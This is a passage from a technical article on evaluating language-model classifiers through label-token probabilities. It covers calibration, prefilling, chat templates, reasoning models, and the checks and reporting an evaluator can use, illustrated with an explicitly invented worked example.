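| LLaMA-2, base | MMLU | 37.6% ± 12.3 → 45.8% ± 14.6 | 41.6% ± 2.2 → 57.4% ± 0.4 |
| LLaMA-2, base | AG News | 60.5% ± 7.6 → 76.8% ± 1.3 | 49.4% ± 3.8 → 49.4% ± 3.8 |
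| LLaMA-2, tuned | AG News | 61.6% ± 3.8 → 75.5% ± 1.4 | 70.4% ± 1.3 → 70.4% ± 1.3 |
| LLaMA-3.2, base | SST-2 | 82.6% ± 5.1 → 56.6% ± 11.6 | 77.6% ± 11.9 → 77.6% ± 11.9 |

Pecher and colleagues conclude that examples help with both prompt formats. For instruction prompts, the evidence comes almost entirely from MMLU, where base LLaMA-3.1 gained 6 points and base LLaMA-2 gained 16. On AG News, adding examples changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points for all six models, which again suggests that the examples may never have reached the models. If so, the results don't show whether examples help on SST-2 and AG News once the prompt states the task.

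Examples can also make scores worse or less stable. They lowered base LLaMA-3.2's score on SST-2. With minimal prompts, they raised base LLaMA-3.1's score on SST-2 by 6 points, but its standard deviation across prompts rose from 7 points to 20.

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, had found similar instability in GPT-3. Reordering the same four SST-2 examples could change the 2.7-billion-parameter version's accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. The model favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt or near its end. When three positive examples preceded one negative example, it answered "negative" for nearly 90% of the reviews. Pecher and colleagues used two examples per class, which avoids an unequal count but not the effect of order.

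### Calibration with an empty input

Zhao and colleagues proposed to measure a model's preference for each label and then divide it out. They call this contextual calibration. (Elsewhere, calibration means the match between confidence and accuracy.) They replace the text to be classified with something that has no content, such as "N/A", keep the rest of the prompt, and record the label shares. The score for a real text is then

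score(ℓ|x) = q(ℓ|x) / q(ℓ|empty)

In their example, a model prompted with two solved reviews gives "N/A" a "positive" share of 0.618, although an unbiased model would give 0.5. If a hypothetical review got shares of 0.58 for "positive" and 0.42 for "negative", dividing each by the matching "N/A" share would give scores of 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10, so the answer would change to "negative". With two labels, the method moves the cut-off for "positive" from a share of 0.5 to 0.618.

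Calibration does not change the model's own probabilities. If the review's two label probabilities were 0.0058 and 0.0042, the label mass would be 0.01 both before and after calibration. Calibration therefore cannot resolve the objection that the labels are too unlikely, but it can remove a constant label bias, which may be why the wrong label scores higher.

Moving the cut-off can improve accuracy a lot. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 labelled too many reviews "positive" with one SST-2 prompt, but a cut-off of 0.68 would have classified 94% of the validation set correctly. Finding that cut-off requires labelled reviews, while the empty input gives an estimate without them. To make the estimate steadier, Zhao and colleagues averaged the results for "N/A", an empty string and a mask marker. They report accuracy gains of up to 30 points for GPT-2 and GPT-3.

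Calibration produced much smaller gains in the newer tests by Pecher and colleagues. They tried several neutral inputs and reported results for the one with the best average, an empty string. With minimal prompts on SST-2, calibration raised accuracy by 1.1 points for base LLaMA-3.1 and 0.7 for base LLaMA-3.2, but lowered it by 1.4 for the tuned LLaMA-3.1. On AG News, it lowered base LLaMA-2's accuracy from 60.5% to 45.9% with minimal prompts and base LLaMA-3.1's from 62.9% to 54.9% with instruction prompts. When the prompt contained solved examples, calibration usually changed accuracy by less than a point or two, although base LLaMA-3.1 again lost 8 points on AG News.

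Calibration also raised base LLaMA-3.1's generation score on AG News from 3.5% to 16.9% with minimal prompts. Correcting only the comparison between labels could not have raised this score, so calibration presumably also adjusted the label tokens' probabilities during generation. Dividing a label's probability by a small number makes it larger, which could make that label the most probable token in the vocabulary.

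The losses probably occur because an empty input can give a poor estimate of the model's bias on real texts. Suppose the bias towards "positive" is a logit gap of 0.5 on real reviews but 1.7 on an empty one. Subtracting 1.7 leaves a bias of 1.2 towards "negative" on real reviews. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a similar problem in tasks that compare two texts. If both the question and the answer are "N/A", the model may predict "entailment" because they are identical, and the correction then penalises "entailment" on every real pair. Subtracting the average gap over a set of real texts, as Guo and Yuan did, avoids the artificial input, but it assumes that the classes are about equally common in that set.

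### Dividing by how likely the answer is in general

Holtzman and colleagues arrived at nearly the same correction from their argument about synonyms. Their score, which they call domain conditional pointwise mutual information, compares an answer's probability after the full prompt with its probability after a short lead-in:

score(y|x) = p(y|x) / p(y|lead-in)

The lead-in is usually the end of the prompt, such as "because" for a question about causes. A rare phrase like "whirlpool bath" has a low probability after both the full prompt and the lead-in alone, so comparing the two probabilities largely cancels the effect of its rarity.

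For a fixed set of one-token labels, mutual-information scoring is the same rule as contextual calibration with a different neutral input, because the total probability on the labels cancels when labels are compared. The two methods can still disagree because the neutral input in contextual calibration keeps the whole prompt, including any solved examples, while the one in mutual-information scoring keeps only the prompt's last words.

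The correction's effect depends heavily on the task and can also vary with model size. On TREC, it raised the accuracy of the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 30.2% to 61.6% but lowered that of the 13-billion-parameter version from 34.0% to 32.4%. The largest version rose from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenbookQA and fell from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easy ARC science questions. Holtzman and colleagues noticed that many correct answers to the easy ARC questions are stock phrases, so the correction removes useful evidence when it discounts an answer's general likelihood.

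The gains of 8 to 26 points on SST-2 were measured with one prompt. Averaged over 15 prompts, the same four GPT-3 models gained between 2 and 10 points. The correction didn't make accuracy less dependent on wording, since the standard deviation across prompts rose for three of the models, in one case from 9.0 points to 15.7.

### Labels of different lengths

Dividing by a neutral probability can fail badly when the labels have several tokens, because a label's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. Suppose any real text makes each label token three times as likely as an empty text does. A one-token label then scores 3 and a four-token label scores 81, whatever the text is about.

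Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that plain calibration of the full labels can perform far worse than no correction. They gave Llama 3.1 8B five solved examples per prompt and measured macro-F1, which averages a score for each class, on a scale of 0 to 100. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia topics, calibration scored 1.0, while comparing the uncorrected probabilities scored 83.4. On a 50-class version of TREC, the scores were 0.2 and 28.2.

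Their remedy is to take the nth root of the probability of an n-token label, for both the real and the neutral input, before dividing. In the made-up example, this lowers the four-token label's score from 81 to 3. Averaged over eight datasets, the method beat the next-best one by 6.9 to 8.8 points, depending on the model. The gains were largest on datasets with long labels or many of them. On Banking77, whose 77 customer requests include "card arrival" and "card delivery estimate", Llama 3.1 8B scored 59.5, up from 37.8 with uncorrected probabilities.

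The method did worse than no correction on AG News (78.0 against 83.8) and SST-5 (38.2 against 42.3). Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute this to the small number of classes, since five examples can show the model every AG News label. The method helps less than it does on average for tasks with few and mostly short labels, like those Pecher and colleagues tested.

### Starting the reply for the model

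In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues tested eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 14 multiple-choice test sets. They began every reply with the prefill "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and compared the logits of the option letters as usual. They also tried instructing the models in the prompt to answer only with one of the options.

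The prefill raised average accuracy for every model, from a gain of 1.8 points for Ministral 8B to 25.9 points for Gemma 2 9B. The table shows accuracy and how often the model's most likely token was an option letter. Values before the arrow are without the prefill, and values after it are with the prefill. SciQ contains science questions, and Social IQa contains questions about social situations.

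| Model | Test set | Top token is an option letter | Label-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SciQ | 2.4% → 100% | 97.1% → 98.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | SciQ | 0% → 99.8% | 31.8% → 98.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 9.5% → 99.3% | 63.1% → 68.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | MMLU | 0% → 99.2% | 33.9% → 72.1% |
| Phi-4 14B | MMLU | 10.7% → 41.2% | 76.4% → 79.7% |
| Ministral 8B | Social IQa | 94.3% → 71.5% | 74.7% → 75.9% |

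On SciQ without the prefill, both Llama and Gemma almost always ranked some other token above all the option letters. When only the letters were compared, Llama scored 97.1% and Gemma only 31.8%, not far above guessing. Gemma's score was a serious underestimate, since it reached 98.3% with the prefill. Because a letter rarely ranked first for either model, the frequency with which one did could not have shown which score to trust.

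Gemma always began its replies with "The", as in "The correct answer is", and the prefill moved the scored position past such an opening. The instruction to answer only with an option had most of the same effect on Gemma, raising its average accuracy by about 23 points. But it lowered Mistral-Nemo's average by about 4 points, while the prefill raised it by 3.

The prefill didn't always make the option letters more prominent. On Social IQa, Ministral's top token was an option letter less often with the prefill, though accuracy rose slightly. The prefill ended in a space, which may have caused the spacing problems that affect other prompts.

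Words put into the model's reply can also affect its choice. On Moral Stories, which asks about moral decisions, the prefill cut Gemma 7B's accuracy from 77.5% to 64.3%. Over ten differently worded prefills, its accuracy averaged 70.4%, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points. Mistral-Nemo's was 9.0 points. On MMLU the wording mattered little, with standard deviations below one point for every model. Cappelletti and colleagues warn that longer prefills may introduce unintended biases.

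Some of the apparent effects of wording probably come from a mistake in the published tables. Zephyr's accuracy on RACE, a reading test, is 87.3% with the standard prefill, but its average over ten prefills, including that one, is 73.4% with a deviation of only 0.26 points. Those figures cannot all be right. Phi-4's are almost exactly the reverse, 73.4% and 87.2%, and the two models show similar mismatches on two other test sets. The main table seems to have their results swapped. If so, the 5.8-point gain that Cappelletti and colleagues credit to alternative wordings for Phi-4 on a logic test would disappear.

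A prefill also makes the model answer before it has worked through the problem. On most test sets, prefilled scores were about as high as those for freely written answers, which Llama 3.1 70B had matched to the options. Prefilled scores were noticeably lower on MathQA, a set of math problems, and on the harder ARC questions. Even so, the prefill raised Phi-4's label-token accuracy on MathQA from 25.0% to 45.0%.

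### Chat templates

In tests by Pecher and colleagues, adding a chat template usually raised scores for generated answers and lowered label-token scores. For the tuned LLaMA-3.1 with minimal prompts, it raised the generation score on MMLU by 29 points but lowered label-token accuracy by 3. On SST-2, label-token accuracy fell from 84.8% to 78.3%. For the tuned LLaMA-3.2 with instruction prompts, label-token accuracy on AG News fell by 14 points, while the generation score rose by 7.

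The position of the lead-in could explain this. Without a template, "All in all, the film was" comes directly before the scored token, so a label can complete the sentence. With the template, the lead-in ends the user's message, and the scored token is the first token of the model's reply. That reply may well start with "The" or "Based", even if the model goes on to give the right label.

If so, a prefill should recover the loss, because it restores a lead-in before the scored token. Pecher and colleagues did not test a prefill, but two sets of results for the tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B on MMLU fit this explanation. In Pecher and colleagues' tests with instruction prompts, the template lowered accuracy from 68.9% to 63.5%. Cappelletti and colleagues, who always used the chat format, measured 63.1% without a prefill and 68.4% with one. The two studies used different prompts, so the close match is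 partly luck.

### Appended placeholder tokens

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Next Token*, start from the observation that a label may come a few words into the reply. The probability that it comes i tokens later is a sum over every possible sequence of i tokens in between, which is far too many to compute. They approximate it by appending i meaningless tokens and reading the next prediction:

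p(label after i tokens | x) ≈ p(label | x, i placeholders)

One forward pass gives these values for every i. The placeholders were 512 appended copies of Llama 2's "unknown word" token. The tests covered the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models on seven datasets, with more than 30 minimal prompts each. Average accuracy rose from 56.5% to 68.7% for the smaller model and from 53.3% to 67.5% for the larger one. The average deviation across prompts fell from 10.2 points to 0.9 for the smaller model, but only from 9.0 to 6.0 for the larger.

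Qian, Zhu and colleagues had raised the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 55.8% to 80.5% on AG News, but Pecher and colleagues found that the base version fell from 60.5% to 41.5% on the same dataset with minimal prompts. In their tests with instruction prompts, base Llama 3.1 fell from 62.9% to 28.3%, and base Llama 3.2 gave every SST-2 sentence the same label.

The reading position probably accounts for much of the difference. For the 13-billion-parameter model, Qian, Zhu and colleagues read a single position that depended on the length of the input and on a setting, η, that they chose for each dataset:

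position = input length × tan(η)

For a 40-token input, their AG News setting of 59 degrees would put the scored position about 67 tokens after the prompt, and their SST-2 setting of 6 degrees would put it about 4 tokens after. For the larger model, they took a vote over a range of positions and added calibration. Pecher and colleagues describe the method as combining the probabilities across the placeholders, which is closer to the voting procedure.

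Choosing a position for each dataset would normally require labelled texts, which a method for classifying without examples is supposed to avoid. But Qian, Zhu and colleagues also report that a single setting of about 5 beat ordinary scoring on average, so tuning does not explain their whole gain. The choice of model may also matter, since the Llama 3 models have no "unknown word" token and may have processed the placeholder as ordinary text.

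The placeholders did not reliably raise the label mass either. For base LLaMA-3.1 with minimal prompts, the mass rose from 0.0006 to 0.0024 on AG News but fell from 0.025 to 0.0023 on SST-2. For base LLaMA-2 on AG News, the placeholders mainly created a strong preference for "world", whose share of the average mass rose from 9% to 58% with minimal prompts.

### Classifying from the hidden state

*Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (Cho, Sakai and colleagues, 2025) classifies texts without label-token logits. For each class, the method averages the network's final internal state, h(x), over 16 labelled texts to get a centroid, c(ℓ). It then gives a new text the class whose centroid is nearest to that text's h(x).

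With two classes, a little algebra turns "nearest" into a linear rule. The classifier returns "positive" if

(c(positive) − c(negative)) · h(x) > ½ (‖c(positive)‖² − ‖c(negative)‖²)

Label-token scoring has the same form, but the two label words' output vectors fix its direction at w(positive) − w(negative), and its cut-off is zero. The usual calibration methods move that cut-off or rotate the boundary within narrow limits. The centroid method learns both the direction and the cut-off from labelled texts.

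The centroid classifier beat the strongest alternative by about 20% on ten datasets and six models, including Llama 2 and Llama 3. Cho and colleagues also measured how much the scores for different classes overlapped. As they added solved examples to the prompt, the overlap shrank with centroids but stayed high with label tokens, so the examples were separating the classes in ways that were barely visible in the label tokens' logits.

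Every method received the same number of labelled texts, but some can make better use of them. Contextual calibration learns only how to rescale each label, while the centroid method learns how the model represents texts of each class. In one test, the centroid method beat the others with only one labelled text per class, so it doesn't need much data.

Cho and colleagues accept that critics could see their method as a simplified linear probe, and reply that it needs fewer texts and no gradient-based training. That is a real advantage for someone who has labelled texts and wants an accurate classifier, but the method does not measure what a model can do from the prompt alone. The classifier would work just as well if the classes had no names, so its accuracy does not show whether the model connects a favourable review with the word "positive".

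## What should an evaluator check and report?

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether label-token scores depend on the text, favour one label or measure something other than the intended classification. A few more checks can, and most use probabilities the scorer has already computed. Guo and colleagues recommend six, which mainly concern the scored tokens, the label mass and the scored position. The example below, whose numbers are all invented, adds checks for label bias and accuracy.

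### A worked example

Staff at a company have marked 80 of 200 customer messages as needing a reply today, and the other 120 can wait. The prompt gives a message, then "Does this message need a reply today?" and "Answer:". The scorer compares " yes" and " no", each with a leading space.

Before scoring, the evaluator should tokenize the whole prompt with each label attached and confirm that the labels start with different tokens. When Guo and colleagues tokenized the labels on their own for Mistral-7B, the label mass appeared to be 0.45, but that was the probability of a bare space. The true mass in the prompt was about 0.000004. They also warn against counting a shared token more than once, a mistake that gave five options a total "probability" of 4.985 in one test. In the example, " yes" and " no" are different single tokens. This check finds wrong tokens and forced ties, but it can't show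 whether the model is about to answer the question.

The median label mass is 0.004, and for 80% of the messages it is between 0.0007 and 0.03. A label is the model's most likely next token for only three messages. The most likely token is usually " The", which starts a description of the customer. A low mass can point to a misspelt label, a missing space or a model that is about to write something other than a label, and the spread shows whether this affects all the messages or only some. Neither the median nor the spread shows whether "yes" scores higher than "no" on the right messages.

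The scorer answers "yes" for 150 messages, made up of 76 of the 80 urgent ones and 74 of the 120 others. That makes 76 + 46 = 122 correct answers, or 61%. For an accuracy a on n texts, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

a ± 1.96 √(a(1 − a)/n)

Here the interval for accuracy runs from 54% to 68%. This excludes the 50% expected from tossing a coin but includes the 60% that the company would get by always answering "no". The scorer's choices do depend on the message, although it looks worthless on accuracy alone. It answers "yes" for 95% of the urgent messages and only 62% of the others. Its AUC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, is 0.89.

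Counting how often the scorer gives each label reveals a strong label bias, but it misses a scorer that gives each label the right number of times to the wrong messages. Only comparing the labels with the staff's answers can detect that error. The interval covers only the variation that comes from which messages are in the test. Biderman and colleagues make the same point about the standard errors in their own software, which describe how much a score would vary with new questions from the same source, not with new prompts or repeated runs.

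The evaluator measures the bias by running the prompt with no message in it. "Yes" gets a share of 0.77. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.77 leaves 84 messages with the answer "yes", 64 of them urgent. Accuracy rises to 82%, with an interval from 77% to 87%, but the label mass is still 0.004. This correction can make results worse, so the evaluator needs to test it against known answers too.

An evaluator can also find the bias by swapping the meaning of the labels. If the prompt instead asks "Can this message wait until tomorrow?", "yes" stands for the other class. With the ordinary cut-off, the scorer again outputs "yes" for 150 of the 200 messages. The two opposite questions have then produced 300 "yes" answers, so at least 100 messages got "yes" both times. Accuracy is now 77%, because the bias towards "yes" favours the more common class. Subtracting the second question's logit gap from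 the first's cancels any bias towards the word "yes" that is the same in both, but not a tendency to treat every message as urgent.

The evaluator then tries two other prompts. One adds "Answer yes or no." to the original question. The other is the original prompt, but each message still has the footer from the company's contact form, "Did we solve your problem? Answer yes or no."

| Prompt | Median label mass | Top token is a label | "Yes" chosen | Accuracy | AUC |
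|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.004 | 3 of 200 | 150 | 61% | 0.89 |
| With "Answer yes or no." | 0.91 | 196 of 200 | 104 | 80% | 0.90 |
| With the form's footer | 0.96 | 200 of 200 | 110 | 48% | 0.49 |

The added instruction raises the label mass more than 200-fold but hardly changes the AUC, so most of the gain in accuracy comes from a smaller bias. With the footer, the model answers the form's question instead of the company's. The label mass is still high, the top token is always a label and neither label dominates, so the fault can be found only by comparing the model's answers with the known ones.

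A similar fault occurs in real software. Guo and colleagues ran a grading prompt from OpenCompass in which "A" means that an answer is correct and "B" that it is incorrect. The prompt also includes the original multiple-choice question and the letter of its correct option. On 500 graded answers, the judge, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gave 44 wrong verdicts when that letter matched the wrong verdict. It gave only one wrong verdict when they reordered the options so that the correct letter was C or D. In the original order, every reply was a valid verdict, so a format check would have missed the errors.

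Trying several prompts also guards against rejecting a capable model because of one format. Biderman and colleagues found that GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% on the easy ARC science questions when they compared the answer texts, but 26.5% when they compared the letters. Its outputs showed it had not followed the lettered format. Several prompts can still share a fault, such as a wrong label token. An evaluator should report every prompt tried, or say how they chose the one they report.

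Finally, the evaluator uses the original prompt and lets the model write 20 tokens for each of 50 messages. Of the 50 replies, 31 give a clear answer, and 27 of those agree with the corrected score. The other 19 only describe the customer. Reading the replies shows what the model was about to do at the scored position and can reveal refusals and late answers. But agreement with the written answers doesn't prove that a score is right. When Guo and colleagues had Qwen3-14B write its forecasts of readers' success, it wrote "70" for 232 of 240 passages, and the AUC was 0.497, about chance.

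### How low is too low?

Guo and colleagues call it "collapse" when the median label mass falls below 0.5, and they treat this as a failure. Below that value, the model puts most of its probability on non-label tokens for at least half of the texts. The threshold is easy to understand, but it is a convention, and nothing changes abruptly at 0.5.

A label is certain to be the top token only above a higher value. With K labels and a mass of m, the most probable label has at least m/K, and no other token can have more than 1 − m. A label must therefore rank first if

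m > K/(K + 1)

A label is certain to rank first only if the labels' total probability, or mass, is above 0.67 for two labels or 0.8 for four. Below that, another token may rank first. In one test by Guo and colleagues, SmolLM2 had a median mass of 0.43, which fails a threshold of 0.5 but would pass one of 0.4. The exact threshold seldom mattered in their main comparison, where most masses were close to zero or one. Checking for a mass of at least 0.5 gave the same result as checking whether a label ranked first in 1,011 of 1,024 cases.

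A more serious objection to a fixed threshold is that scores far below it can be informative. Guo and colleagues used G-Eval's prompts to have seven models rate 1,600 summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The model's top token was not a permitted digit in any of the 44,800 ratings, yet the scores' correlation with human ratings ranged from −0.06 to 0.63 across the 28 combinations of model and quality. Some of these scores were useless and others moderately good, and the rank of the labels could not have distinguished them.

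Adding the missing space to the prompts and scoring the full options raised the correlation in 19 of the 28 combinations and lowered it in nine. In half of the combinations, the change was too large to attribute to chance. A low mass is therefore a good reason to inspect the prompt and read some outputs, but the evaluator needs known answers to decide whether to keep the score and whether a repair has improved it.

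### What evaluation software reports

The LM Evaluation Harness computes nearly everything needed to find the label mass but doesn't list the mass as a metric. For multiple-choice tasks, the harness's *Scoring & Metrics* gives two default scores, accuracy and accuracy adjusted for answer length.

LM Evaluation Harness' *Metrics* lists several optional measures that are more informative:

- `exact_match_mc` counts an item as correct only if the model would have written the right answer when always choosing its most probable token. For one-token labels, ordinary accuracy minus this score is the fraction of items on which the scorer gave credit for a label that was not the top token. With the original prompt in the worked example, the difference would be at least 59.5 points.
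- `acc_mutual_info` subtracts each answer's log-probability without the question, which is a form of the empty-input correction. Biderman and colleagues call it nonstandard.
- The Matthews correlation coefficient compares the chosen labels with the right ones. It is about 0 for a scorer that always gives the same answer, and 0.38 for the original prompt in the example, even though accuracy there barely beats always answering "no".
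- `brier_score` measures the squared error of the label shares, so the label mass cancels out. `logprob` gives the raw log-probability of the right answer, which combines the mass and the share.

An evaluator can calculate the mass from the harness's output. LM Evaluation Harness' *Concepts & Architecture* says the model returns two values for each option, its log-probability and whether the model would have written it. If the labels are different single tokens, the mass is the sum of the exponentials of their log-probabilities. The harness can also save the results for each item, so the evaluator can find the median and spread without rerunning the model.

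Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026) published version 0.4.12 of the LM Evaluation Harness in May 2026. The harness's *Migration Guide* for version 0.5 describes an easier way to compare prompts. Adding `@mcqa`, `@cloze` or `@generate` to a task's name runs the same questions with lettered options, answer texts or written answers, respectively. The harness also reports standard errors by default.

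Some faults are unlikely in the harness's standard tasks. The harness moves a space at the end of a prompt into the label, which avoids a common spacing error. Guo and colleagues also found that none of its tasks with fixed answers uses a prompt that quotes one question, along with that question's answer instruction, and then asks a different question. People who write their own grading or confidence prompts have more reason to check for this second fault.

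OLMES, an evaluation standard that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, tests base models on both option letters and answer texts and reports the higher accuracy. This avoids underrating models that cannot yet use lettered options, such as GPT-NeoX-20B. But that accuracy doesn't show how much probability the model gave the labels.

A published result should include accuracy and its interval, the median label mass and its spread, how often the model chose each label, and the frequency of each class. It should also give the exact prompts, including any space at the end, and the tokens that the scorer compared. If the evaluator releases the log-probabilities for every item, readers can calculate most of the rest.

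### When the interface hides the probabilities

Many commercial interfaces don't return the probabilities that these checks need. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, by Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, lists OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock as examples. However, Marcuzzo and colleagues did get token probabilities for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both reports could be right if access depends on the model or changed between the studies. An evaluator should test whether the exact model they plan to use returns probabilities, and report the date of the test and the number of tokens with probabilities returned.

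Even an interface that returns probabilities usually gives them only at positions in the text the model wrote. If the model writes "Sports", the evaluator may see the probability of "Business" as an alternative first token, but not the probability that "& Finance" would have followed "Business". This makes multi-token labels hard to score.

A label that is missing from the returned list does not have a probability of zero. Suppose the listed tokens have a combined probability T, and the least likely of them has probability s. A missing label then satisfies

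p(missing label) ≤ min(s, 1 − T)

If at least one label is in the list, the most probable listed label is the scorer's answer, apart from possible ties, but the shares remain uncertain. Suppose that for one customer message " yes" has a probability of 0.004, " no" is missing, s is 0.001 and T is 0.97. The probability of " no" is then at most 0.001, so the share of "yes" is at least 0.004/0.005 = 0.80, and the answer is still "yes" after the cut-off moves to 0.77. If " yes" had a probability of only 0.002, its share could be as low as 0.67, which is below the cut-off, so the corrected answer would be unknown.

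If no label appears in the list of most likely tokens, the item has no label-token answer, and assigning the labels equal values only creates a tie. Dropping the item changes the test set, so the evaluator should count such items and report them separately. They can be common. AlpacaEval's software reads the five most likely tokens, and Guo and colleagues found that for Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B, neither permitted label was among those five on any of 64 items.

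An evaluator who can't get token probabilities can still score written answers, and can estimate confidence by asking the model for a percentage or by sampling several answers. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared these methods for Qwen3-32B on four classification datasets. The stated percentage separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.661, compared with 0.623 for the probability of the label token and 0.573 for agreement among four sampled answers. But stated percentages are coarse. On SST-2, the model used only eight different values and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers.

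### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the position right after the prompt is the wrong place to look for a label. When Guo and colleagues ran lm-polygraph's confidence score on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with reasoning switched on, the marker that opens the reasoning was the most likely token on all 64 test items. lm-polygraph therefore measured the model's confidence in "True" just before the model began reasoning. In each of two larger tests, its answer step also stopped after the marker and a line break on all 500 questions, leaving no answer to assess.

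The labels' shares at that position may still be informative, but they can reflect only what the model has computed from the prompt, without the working it would normally write. For a hard mathematics problem, they could be very different from the shares after that working.

To score the model as people use it, the evaluator should let it finish its reasoning, add the marker that closes the reasoning and any lead-in to the answer, and then compare the labels. This gives p(ℓ|x, r), the probability of label ℓ after the prompt x and one particular piece of reasoning r. The model's overall probability of reaching that label is an average over all the reasoning it might have written:

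p(ℓ|x) = Σ p(r|x) · p(ℓ|x, r), where the sum runs over every possible r

Scoring the labels after only one piece of reasoning can make the model look more certain than it is. Suppose the model reasons through the same question ten times, concludes "yes" seven times and "no" three times, and gives its conclusion a share of 0.99 each time. Any single run suggests near certainty, but the average share of "yes" is about 0.70. An evaluator who wants only the model's answer can use one run, but one who wants a confidence score needs to average several.

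Switching reasoning off avoids the problem of position but tests the model in a different mode, which the evaluator should report. Software settings for reasoning models may not solve the problem. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lm-eval* describes an option, added to the harness in version 0.4.9.1, that removes the reasoning from a model's output before scoring. This helps with written answers, but the harness's multiple-choice requests contain only a prompt and an option, so they score the option before the model has written any reasoning, unless the evaluator has already put that reasoning in the prompt.
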